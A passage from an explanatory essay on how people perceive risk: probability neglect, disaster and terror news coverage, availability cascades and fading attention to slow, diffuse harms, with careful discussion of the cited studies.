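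The donations can't establish that one child can matter more to the public than 250,000 deaths, though people often cite this case to show it. As with Jessica McClure, the difference may lie in how many people heard, since more than 20 million saw the photograph on social media. The fund was also only four weeks old, so its records don't cover how Swedes had responded to the first four years of the war. They do show that 250,000 deaths were not enough to keep donations high in late August, and that the deaths and the photograph together were not enough in October.

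Larger losses of life did not reliably have the same effect as the photograph of Kurdi. In May 2016, some 700 refugees drowned in a single day, but the drownings received much less coverage and politicians did little in response. A short period of alarm can still have lasting results if it comes when there is a decision to influence. Canada was about to hold an election, and *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* describes how the photograph helped make refugees a major issue in it. Canada then resettled some 40,000 Syrians over two years. In a survey of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees, 83 percent said Kurdi's death had influenced them to take part.

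### Judging two cases side by side

Most experiments on numbing show each person a single case, which may make people seem less sensitive to numbers than they are. Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, instead showed each of 1,348 people several appeals, for groups of up to 12 victims, and people gave more to the larger groups. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, cites a clearer result about polar bears. People who saw only one appeal offered the same amount whether it would save 100 bears or 200, while people who saw both offered twice as much for 200.

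A likely reason is that a number is hard to judge on its own. Most people agree that saving more lives is better, but few could say whether 4,500 lives is a lot without a second number to compare it with. Meier notes that Butts and colleagues left out studies that let people compare cases, so their average describes only cases that people see without a comparison.

Meier also examined more than 60,000 appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe, where visitors see many projects at once. Projects with more people in the main picture raised as much money as others or, in some analyses, more. But the number of people pictured is a poor guide to how many would benefit, so this is only modest evidence.

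Comparing treatments can change what people consider fair. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. Most set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The students then saw three treatments listed together, with the number of lives each would save. A majority preferred the one that would save the most people, although it would reduce deaths from its disease by only 7 percent.

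Seeing several cases doesn't always make people more sensitive to the number of lives at stake. The students who rated the water plane went through eight scenarios in a row and still favoured the small camps. Västfjäll and colleagues' 107 students saw groups of every size and gave slightly less to the larger ones. Seeing several cases probably makes people notice whatever differs most obviously between them, which may be a percentage or a face rather than the number of lives.

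The public usually learns about a slow, diffuse harm from a single number, with nothing to compare it to. Someone who reads that a contaminant killed 4,000 people last year would probably react much the same to 2,000 or 8,000. The easiest comparison is with the year before, but if deaths rise by 2 percent a year, the two figures will look almost the same. A comparison over a longer period might cause more concern, since *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* reports that people give more towards problems they believe are getting worse. At 2 percent a year, annual deaths double in 35 years, but few people will see the first and last figures together unless someone puts them side by side.

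## How much does probability matter when a danger is vivid?

If the contaminant in the water gave each of 10 million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death instead of 1 in 100,000, it would kill about 10 people instead of 100. People who cared only about the expected toll would be a tenth as concerned. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people who feel a strong emotion about an outcome think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein, a legal scholar, was writing soon after the September 11 attacks, when frightened Americans were buying gas masks and antibiotics against anthrax.

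Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often affect what people do, but thinks they affect it far less than they should. Probability neglect is different from misjudging the probability. Someone who remembers several plane crashes may avoid flying because they overestimate the chance of another. Someone else may know that the chance is tiny and still avoid flying, perhaps because they expect to be frightened for the whole flight. Since both behave the same way, it is hard to tell from their behaviour which mistake, if either, each is making.

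Sunstein asked 83 law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Each student answered only one version, and the average answers were:

| Risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
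|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |
| Increase | 173% | 81% |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter less to students who read the vivid description. The percentage increases fit his prediction, but with so few students, the difference between them could easily be chance. In dollars, the two increases are nearly the same, at $123 and $108. The results could equally mean that the gruesome description added about $50 whatever the probability.

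The answer sheet may also have affected the results. Students chose from seven amounts, the highest of which was "$800 or more". When the smaller risk was described vividly, the median answer was $100, and the sheet had no separate option for ten times that amount.

Students who read the plain description would pay only 2.7 times as much to remove ten times the risk. Converted into the value of a statistical life, their answers come to $71 million per death prevented at the lower risk and $19 million at the higher one.

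### Paying to avoid an electric shock

Sunstein found the clearest support for probability neglect in an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. People imagined taking part in a study with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or some chance of losing $20. They said how much they would pay to avoid the shock or the loss. The median answer rose from $1 at a 1 percent chance to $18 at a 99 percent chance for the cash loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

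The probability rose 99-fold in both cases. Payments rose 18-fold for the cash and only 1.4-fold for the shock. We can summarise this with the same kind of formula that describes numbing:

payment = k × p^b

In the formula payment = kp^b, p is the probability of the loss, k is what a person would pay to avoid a loss that is certain, and b measures sensitivity to probability. If b = 1, payments are proportional to the probability. The answers give a b of about 0.63 for the cash and 0.08 for the shock. Doubling the probability would therefore raise the payment by about 55 percent for the cash but by less than 6 percent for the shock.

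Even the payments to avoid losing cash were not proportional to the probability. People would pay five times the expected loss of 20 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20. The payments to avoid a shock were much further from proportional. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of a shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance, but the median answer was about 70 times that. Most of what people would pay was to avoid having even a slight chance of a shock.

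Rottenstreich and Hsee expected the same pattern with pleasant outcomes. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that reran well-known psychology experiments. This time, 51 percent chose the certain kiss and 47 percent the unlikely one, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page lists this as the only replication and marks it as a failure. The page lists no replication of the shock experiment, which matters more here because it concerns a danger.

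Experiments on drug side effects provide better evidence about unpleasant outcomes. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the loss of the amount the student would pay to avoid it. For example, suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. A choice between a 15 percent chance of fever and a 10 percent chance of insomnia became a choice between a 15 percent chance of losing 20 francs and a 10 percent chance of losing 25.

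A consistent person would choose the same way both times, but the students reversed their choices 46 percent of the time. In a later experiment, Pachur and colleagues tracked what information people looked up and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

People might be ignoring probabilities in these choices, or taking them into account in a distorted way. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tried to find out which, using 82 students and more choices per student. They described distortion with this formula:

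w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The weight w(p) is how much an outcome with probability p counts in someone's choice. A smaller γ makes the weight less sensitive to probability, and a larger δ raises it overall. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability. For money, the students' average values were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72, so a 1 percent chance counted as about 15 percent and a 99 percent chance as about 94 percent. For side effects shown without prices, the averages were γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58, so a 1 percent chance counted as about 54 percent and a 99 percent chance as about 96 percent. This resembles the shock result, though individual students differed widely from these averages.

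Suter and colleagues then compared this formula with a rule that ignores probability and picks the drug with the milder side effect. The rule best described 31 percent of the students, the formula best described 29 percent, and neither described the other 40 percent. When the same students made choices about money, the formula fitted 95 percent of them and the rule fitted none. In the earlier experiment, 76 percent of people seemed to ignore probability, but the only alternative considered was that people weigh probabilities without distortion.

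One objection to the shock experiment is that people can multiply $20 by 1 percent but can't multiply a shock by 1 percent. Suter and colleagues therefore showed some students the name of each side effect along with the price the students had put on it, but this made little difference. So emotion probably makes people less sensitive to probability, but only a minority seem to ignore probability completely. Fever and flatulence aren't very frightening, though, and stronger fears might have a larger effect.

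### Fear and expected deaths

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) offers an explanation for such results. Most theories of choice assume that people judge how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, then combine the two. The paper proposes that the fear people feel while deciding also influences their choice directly. This fear can differ from their own judgment of the risk, because a mental picture of an accident is much the same whether the accident is likely or not.

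Sunstein describes two experiments that fit this hypothesis. In one, people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of getting it made no difference. In the other, people would pay less for a risky investment if a loss was more likely, but their reported worry hardly changed.

If worry hardly depends on probability, surveys of worry are harder to interpret. People who tell a pollster that they are very worried about AI causing human extinction may have very different probabilities in mind.

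Paul Slovic found in 1987 that the public's ratings of hazards didn't follow expected deaths closely. Dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, predicted the ratings better. People were also more wary of unfamiliar hazards, meaning those that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths much more closely.

These findings complicate the comparison between the ferry and the contaminant. The ferry accident is catastrophic, but the contaminant is invisible and slow to act, and nobody chose to drink it. A diffuse hazard can be frightening if it has the right associations. Sunstein cites experiments that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that can build up in houses. When the risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the nuclear waste, and the difference was about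 as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000.

Slovic thought experts should respect such reactions, because the public cares about things that death counts leave out, such as whether a risk is voluntary and who bears it. Sunstein agrees that these things matter but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. The nuclear waste experiments support both views to some extent. It is reasonable to be angrier about nuclear waste than about radon, because someone is responsible for the waste and nobody is responsible for radon. But a concern for fairness can't easily explain why people reacted to the waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

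### Road deaths after September 11

After hijackers crashed four planes on September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. That October, passengers flew 20 percent fewer miles than a year earlier. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many people died because they drove instead.

Gigerenzer estimated how many fatal crashes to expect after the September 11 attacks by taking the average for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and adding nine, because the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly worse than that average. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 deaths he counts on the four planes. Driving on rural interstate highways, where many long trips take place, had grown by about 1 percent in the months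 before the attacks. In the last three months of 2001, it was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier. The growth stopped after about a year, when fatal crashes also returned to normal.

Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe the dispute that followed. Gigerenzer had reported no tests of statistical significance. Su and colleagues ran some and found no significant nationwide increase in driving. Driving had already been growing by an average of 2.91 percent a year since 1970. Road deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. Su and colleagues suggested that the attacks had left people there stressed and driving badly.

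Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded to the claim that driving didn't increase with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by an average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. It rose most in states with many highways, and traffic deaths rose where driving did, whether or not the state was near New York. This is good evidence that driving increased, but stress may still have caused some of the deaths.

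Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, also found an increase in driving deaths after allowing for trends, weather and road conditions. They estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all. Gigerenzer's method gives about 336 for October, November and December together, roughly a third of their estimate for that period. Some increase in deaths seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

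It is harder to show that fear caused the increase. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a comment on an earlier version of Gigerenzer's estimate, asks whether he committed the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National totals don't show whether the people who died on the road would otherwise have flown. Some may have driven because new security checks made flying slower.

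People who were afraid to fly after the September 11 attacks may not have been neglecting probability, since nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings would follow. But Gigerenzer notes that a nonstop flight was normally about as dangerous as driving 12 miles. Driving 300 miles instead of flying would have been safer only if flying had become about 25 times as dangerous. An increase that large was possible in October, but much less plausible by the following summer, when fatal road crashes were still above the baseline.

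How much harm people do themselves by avoiding a vivid danger depends a great deal on what they do instead. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. In London, bombings killed 52 people in 2005. Ayton and colleagues found that over the following months, passengers made 7.1 percent fewer underground journeys than expected from past trends, while cycling was 10.6 percent above its expected level. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed.

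### When small risks count as zero

People often ignore small risks altogether. In a study Sunstein reports, 90 percent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip. At two trips a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to about 1 percent.

Insurance experiments show a similar pattern. Below some probability, people will pay almost nothing for cover, and above it they will pay much more than the expected loss. Sunstein concludes that people tend to sort situations into safe and unsafe. This may be sensible for an individual, for whom a 1 in 500,000 risk of death isn't worth worrying about. But if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will die.

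People also dismiss small chances of something good. Marginal Revolution's *Is there a neglect of low-probability gains?* (2022) quotes a summary of seven experiments with 2,890 adults, who tended to turn down unlikely opportunities, such as a 1 percent chance of $99, even when trying cost them little or nothing. This is hard to reconcile with paying $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock, unless people treat a small probability as zero until something makes them picture the outcome.

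Another reason people ignore small risks is that they rarely see them cause harm. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported that people who learn the odds of a gamble by trying it out choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are.

Suppose a product harms its user once in every 1,000 uses, and a million people each use it 100 times. The chance that a given person sees no harm is:

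0.999^100 ≈ 0.905

So about 905,000 people would have had 100 uneventful uses, and the product would look safe to them. The other 95,000 would have had at least one bad experience in 100 uses, so the risk would look at least ten times as high to them as it is. The average of everyone's experience would match the true risk, but nine people in ten would underestimate it. The product would have caused about 100,000 harmful incidents.

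If a million people each use something 100 times, and each use carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, about 905,000 of them will see no harm. Those who conclude that it is safe aren't necessarily reasoning badly, since they have seen nothing go wrong, but they would be wrong to treat 100 uses as a large sample. Even if the risk were 3 percent per use, about one person in twenty would be unharmed after 100 uses. At 1 in 1,000, a person would need 693 uses to be more likely than not to have seen any harm. The 905,000 could learn more from the experience of the other 95,000, if they heard about it from the news or their neighbours.

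This assumes people recognise the harm when it happens. If the product caused an illness ten years later, all 100 uses might seem uneventful to nearly all the million users, including those it had harmed. People who drink the contaminated water are in much the same position, though they may have drunk it tens of thousands of times.

### Likely but undramatic harms

Probability neglect alone doesn't predict that people will ignore a likely but undramatic harm. In the shock experiment, people would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock as to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, but when the chance was 99 percent, they would pay almost twice as much to avoid losing the money. If the same holds outside the laboratory, people should care about a dull harm once they know it will almost certainly happen to them. They would still spend too much on unlikely, frightening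 dangers, which may leave less money and attention for dull ones.

A harm can be nearly certain for a population and very unlikely for each person in it. If 10 million people drink tap water with a contaminant that will almost certainly kill about 100 of them, each person's risk is 1 in 100,000. Unless something makes them picture the illness, most people will probably treat that risk as zero. A harm that takes $20 from everyone is different, because each person can expect to lose the money. If people still don't complain, they probably haven't noticed the loss or don't think $20 is worth complaining about.

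Gigerenzer gives the example of preventable medical errors, which by one estimate killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. He thinks few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this. Avoiding hospitals isn't quite comparable to avoiding flights, since a sick person who stays away from hospital may be in more danger than one who goes. But by that estimate, the errors killed at least 14 times as many people each year as died in the September 11 attacks.

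People may be especially slow to worry about a harm that comes from something they like. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large studies that replicated an older finding that people who learned a technology had greater benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, although the information was only about the benefits. A useful product that harms its users rarely and quietly would therefore seem safe both because people like it and because their own experience with it has been good.

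Sunstein recommends that officials describe the worst case instead of giving statistics when they want the public to take a real danger more seriously. That could work for the contaminant, which can cause a painful death. It would work less well for a harm that leaves millions of people slightly worse off, because even an honest account of the worst case would not be very frightening.

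## Why do sudden events get more attention than larger trends?

A reporter can write about a ferry accident on the day it happens, but deaths from a contaminant are spread out over time, so there is no single day on which to report them. People who read about the ferry may also remember it for a long time. Both the news coverage and these memories could make accidents seem to cause a larger share of deaths than they do.

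### Which deaths come to mind

People often have to judge how common something is without any figures. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people do this by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. For example, someone may judge how common heart attacks are in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It misleads people when examples are easy to recall for some other reason, such as a frightening news report.

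In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death. Most people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Some 80 percent thought accidents killed more people than strokes, when strokes killed 85 percent more. People also tended to think murder was more common than suicide, though there were 23 percent fewer murders. Participants couldn't avoid such biases even when told to.

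A local newspaper had a similar slant. It reported murders 9.6 times as often as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space. In a year, it never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that unrepresentative news was one reason for people's mistakes, and textbooks have repeated the idea since.

Newspapers clearly favour dramatic deaths, but it is doubtful that this distorts people's estimates of how common such deaths are. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the original study never tested the pattern statistically. Pachur sorted the causes of death into 22 dramatic ones, such as floods, and 17 undramatic ones, such as diabetes, and compared the American data with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the Americans overestimated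 them. Across the three countries, the results were about seven times as probable if drama had no effect on people's estimates as if it had some effect.

The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. So people may well use the availability heuristic but discount examples they know only from the news. The three studies had 204 participants between them. But Pachur also looked at eight sets of estimates from studies that hadn't measured media coverage, and most showed no bias towards dramatic deaths either.

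People can judge common causes of death fairly well from the deaths of people they know. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, or roughly 1 person in 460 each year, so someone who knows 200 people might lose one of them to it every couple of years. At the contaminant's rate of 1 in 100,000, only about 1 person in 500 would know one of its victims. People could therefore have a fair idea of what kills most of their neighbours without knowing about the contaminant.

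Someone can also know that strokes kill far more people than murderers do and still spend the evening talking about a murder. Pachur's results concern what people believe about death tolls, so they don't show whether the news affects what people worry about or discuss.

### Which deaths make the news

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with articles mentioning those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of the deaths and 7 percent of the coverage. Murder and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed only 16 people. Coverage differed much less between the three outlets than one might expect from their politics.

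In the *New York Times*, murder's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism the ratio was over 18,000, but that figure is weak evidence about editors' judgment. Terrorism caused 16 of the more than 2.3 million deaths, so even 1 percent of the coverage would have produced a ratio of about 1,500. The comparison also counted only American deaths, while an article that mentions terrorism may be about an attack or a war abroad.

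Our World in Data blames the mismatch between news coverage and causes of death partly on readers, who prefer stories about particular people, and partly on the nature of news, because tomorrow's headline about heart disease would be the same as today's. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019), a reply to an older version of the comparison, argues that news is necessarily a distorted picture of reality, since in most places nothing unusual is happening. Our World in Data agrees that coverage shouldn't match the death statistics exactly, but worries that readers forget the difference.

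The evidence that they do forget is mixed. In a 2024 survey, 33 percent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely or never did. But people who are afraid of crime, or who live where there is a lot of it, may follow crime news more often. Gallup's surveys are stronger evidence. In 23 of 27 surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over that period. This is compatible with Pachur's findings. A person might be able to tell from acquaintances that murder is rarer than cancer, but would know of too few murders among them to tell whether the rate was rising or falling.

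### What coverage changes

It is hard to tell whether news coverage affects how governments respond to a harm. Severe disasters get more coverage and more aid, so coverage and aid would rise together even if officials never watched the news. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) addressed this problem by looking at what else was happening when each disaster struck.

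"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" examines 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. One was a storm in India in May 1999 that killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American aid. A year earlier, on a day with less news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days later, the American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released aid.

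The Olympic Games allow a more systematic comparison because they take up a lot of airtime but don't affect how severe disasters are. During the Games, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the networks' evening news and about 6 points less likely to receive aid. Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how many minutes each broadcast spent on its top three stories, as a sign of how much other news there was. When that figure was 2.4 minutes higher in the weeks after a disaster, the chance of coverage was 4 points lower and the chance of aid 3 points lower.

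If other news reduces aid only by pushing disasters off the air, we can estimate the effect of coverage by dividing one fall by the other:

effect of coverage on aid = fall in chance of aid / fall in chance of coverage = 3/4 = 0.75

Eisensee and Strömberg's fuller estimates are around 0.7, meaning that about seven in ten disasters that lost their coverage to other stories also lost their aid. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be as low as two in ten. The estimate also applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The largest disasters get aid regardless of coverage. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg doubt that coverage raises the chance of aid by more than about 16 percentage points.

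They also estimated how many deaths each type of disaster needs to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption:

| Type of disaster | Share on US television news | Deaths needed to match one death in an eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

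An often-quoted estimate is that a food shortage would have to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of network coverage. People sometimes quote the figure for drought instead, because the paper's introduction contains that error. The estimate is a long extrapolation. The networks were 64 percentage points more likely to cover an eruption than an otherwise comparable food shortage, and a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about 14 points. Closing the gap would therefore take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 40,000 times as many deaths. If the gap were 54 points, which is well within the margin of error, the multiple would be about 7,500. The data included only 38 food shortages, and none killed 40,000 times as many people as a typical eruption. Still, the slow disasters all rank near the bottom for coverage,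 even though droughts killed more people per disaster than any other type.

News coverage can prompt officials to help even if the public isn't alarmed. Officials may respond to pressure from viewers, but they may also expect good publicity from helping, or take a news report as a sign that voters care. Eisensee and Strömberg couldn't tell which of these reasons applied.

### How one event comes to stand for a wider danger

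In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Probably nobody will ever die from the radiation it released, but the accident led to stricter rules, less use of reactors around the world and more opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how an event can have consequences so far out of proportion to its direct harm.

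In their account, most people learn about an event through others, including scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends. Each passes on some facts, drops others and adds an interpretation. During the Three Mile Island accident, reporters relayed a warning that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. A danger tends to seem greater when there are many reports of it, when the reports are dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the subject already has frightening associations, such as mushroom clouds.

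People then interpret what they have heard, using mental shortcuts and their own values, and compare their impressions with those of people they know. Some act, perhaps by protesting or refusing to buy a product, and the effects of their actions spread. After Three Mile Island, the effects reached the plant's owner, then the rest of the nuclear industry, and possibly other complicated technologies such as genetic engineering. Sometimes these effects increase the physical danger. Operators around the world began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

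The same process can make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which attracted little public interest relative to the number of people they killed. Because their account covers both exaggeration and neglect, it can describe almost any reaction afterwards, but it doesn't predict which dangers people will exaggerate and which they will ignore. They presented it as a framework for building a theory. Some of their evidence was a supposed link between news coverage and estimates of death tolls, which Pachur later failed to find.

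Individual steps are easier to test. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed information about a controversial subject from one to the next, and the risk came to seem greater along the way.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a belief about a danger can spread. People who know little about a subject reasonably learn from what others seem to believe. Suppose a town thinks its water is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each resident has some private evidence that is right two times out of three. The first two residents to speak have evidence of danger and say so. A third has evidence that the water is safe, but that is one piece against two, so she sensibly concludes that it is dangerous. Everyone after her does the same, whatever their own evidence suggests.

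If the water is safe, the chance that the first two residents are both misled is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 9. If they are, the whole town ends up believing in a danger that doesn't exist. Economists call this an informational cascade. Some people also repeat the common view, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want their neighbours' approval. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily, which makes it more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade.

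Their main examples are scares that they think went too far, such as the one over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a chemical dump. But the public can stay unworried about a real harm for the same reason that a scare keeps growing. If the water is dangerous, the same arithmetic gives a 1 in 9 chance that the first two residents will both say it is safe. If they do, everyone who suspects otherwise will dismiss their own evidence.

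It usually takes a striking event to start a cascade of alarm, as the photograph of Alan Kurdi did for Syrian refugees. Political scientists call such an event a focusing event when it puts an issue before lawmakers. Campaigners know this and look for suitable events. By 2000, American opponents of genetically modified crops had achieved little by warning about long-term risks. They then sent supermarket food to a laboratory, which found that taco shells contained traces of StarLink, a type of corn that regulators had approved only for animals. The discovery led to a large recall, and the campaigners hoped it would also make officials reconsider their whole approach to such crops.

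Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns like this can do good by drawing attention to old problems that people rarely discuss. They want better safeguards against harmful campaigns, including an easily accessible database of scientific information about risks. They chose examples where they thought a cascade had exaggerated a danger, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Why attention fades

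The best-known account of how public attention to a problem rises and falls is "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on environmental problems by the economist Anthony Downs. At first only experts and a few campaigners care about the problem, though it may already be serious. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. After a while they learn how much a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Interest falls as some people become discouraged and others become bored, and another problem usually replaces it. The original problem then gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and laws created during the alarm may survive.

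Downs thought only some problems follow this path. The most likely to do so harm only a minority at any time, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and provide little exciting news after the first shock. Many diffuse harms fit this description, including traffic fumes.

Later research partly supports this. The US federal government creates and reorganises agencies in waves, which come at different times in different policy areas and usually peak when public concern is highest or soon after. But governments often continue this work after the public has lost interest, replacing the first agencies with new ones.

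Attention doesn't always fade quickly. In *AIDS in the 1980s* (1991), Rogers, Dearing and Chang observe that theories about competition between news stories explain why coverage is brief better than why it sometimes lasts. AIDS received fairly little coverage in America until 1985, when the actor Rock Hudson announced that he had it, but it then stayed in the news for years. Attention to climate change has repeatedly risen and fallen. ARRC's *The Issue-Attention Cycle* (2013), an Australian article since updated, says the subject seemed to have finally escaped the cycle in early 2020, after severe bushfires, but the Covid-19 pandemic began soon afterwards.

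### When attention to events is reasonable

People may be right to pay more attention to a surprising event than to one more death from a familiar cause, because they can learn more from it. Kasperson and colleagues call this an event's signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider concern, since people understand trains fairly well. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may suggest that the people in charge don't understand the technology, and that worse accidents will follow.

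Suppose that a new kind of plant is either safe, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, or dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance. Experts think it is probably safe, at odds of 9 to 1. Then, in its first year, it has an accident. Accidents are 100 times as likely at a dangerous plant, so the odds change as follows:

safe : dangerous = 9 × 1 : 1 × 100 = 9 : 100

After the accident, the probability that the plant is dangerous rises from 10 percent to about 92 percent, and the expected chance of an accident next year rises from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 110. Both would rise just as much if the accident had hurt nobody. One more death from heart disease, on top of some 700,000 a year, would not change our estimate of how dangerous heart disease is.

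This is a good defence of some reactions that look excessive if we only count deaths. The first Tylenol poisonings, for example, revealed a danger that few people had considered. Signal value could also help a slow harm get attention once, when scientists first discover it. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of events with a high signal value include a report that industrial chemicals are depleting the ozone layer. But the harm may continue for decades after the discovery stops being surprising.

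But the defence doesn't apply to most of the attention events receive. Murder is about as familiar as any cause of death, and we learn very little about the national murder rate from one more murder, yet murder's share of news coverage is far larger than its share of deaths. The defence also can't explain why disasters receive less aid during the Olympics, since the Games don't change what we can learn from an earthquake or how much help its victims need.

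Focusing on sudden events also overlooks how much we can learn from a trend. The yearly total of deaths from heart disease is informative even though a single death carries almost no information. If about 730,000 people die of it in a year and the deaths are independent, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than 2,000. A rise of 2 percent would be nearly 15,000 extra deaths. Real totals vary more than this because of harsh winters and an ageing population, but a rise that size would still be worth investigating. It could mean far more deaths than an accident at a plant, yet it would appear only as a slightly larger number in a table.

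## Do people notice when conditions worsen slowly?

People who never look at national death statistics can still notice a trend if it affects their own lives. A popular story suggests that they often won't. In the story, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that slowly heats up stays until it dies.

Real frogs do not behave as they do in the boiling frog story. Rubacek and Vasquez trace the story to the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who in 1869 wanted to know whether the soul was in the brain or the spinal cord. He found that a frog without its brain would stay in slowly heating water, while an intact frog got out. Some later experimenters reported that intact frogs would also stay if the water warmed gradually enough, but modern biologists reject this. They also point out that a frog in boiling water would die before it could jump.

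Writers still compare people to the boiling frog, as researchers did in a 2026 study of how using AI affects human thinking. The comparison may mean that people fail to notice a slow change or that they notice it and get used to it, and there is better evidence that they get used to it.

### Shifting baselines

People judge whether something has got worse by comparing it with what they consider normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field tended to treat the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal. By the time the next generation started work there were fewer fish, and they took the smaller stocks as normal. A huge loss over a century could therefore look modest to every scientist who studied it. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

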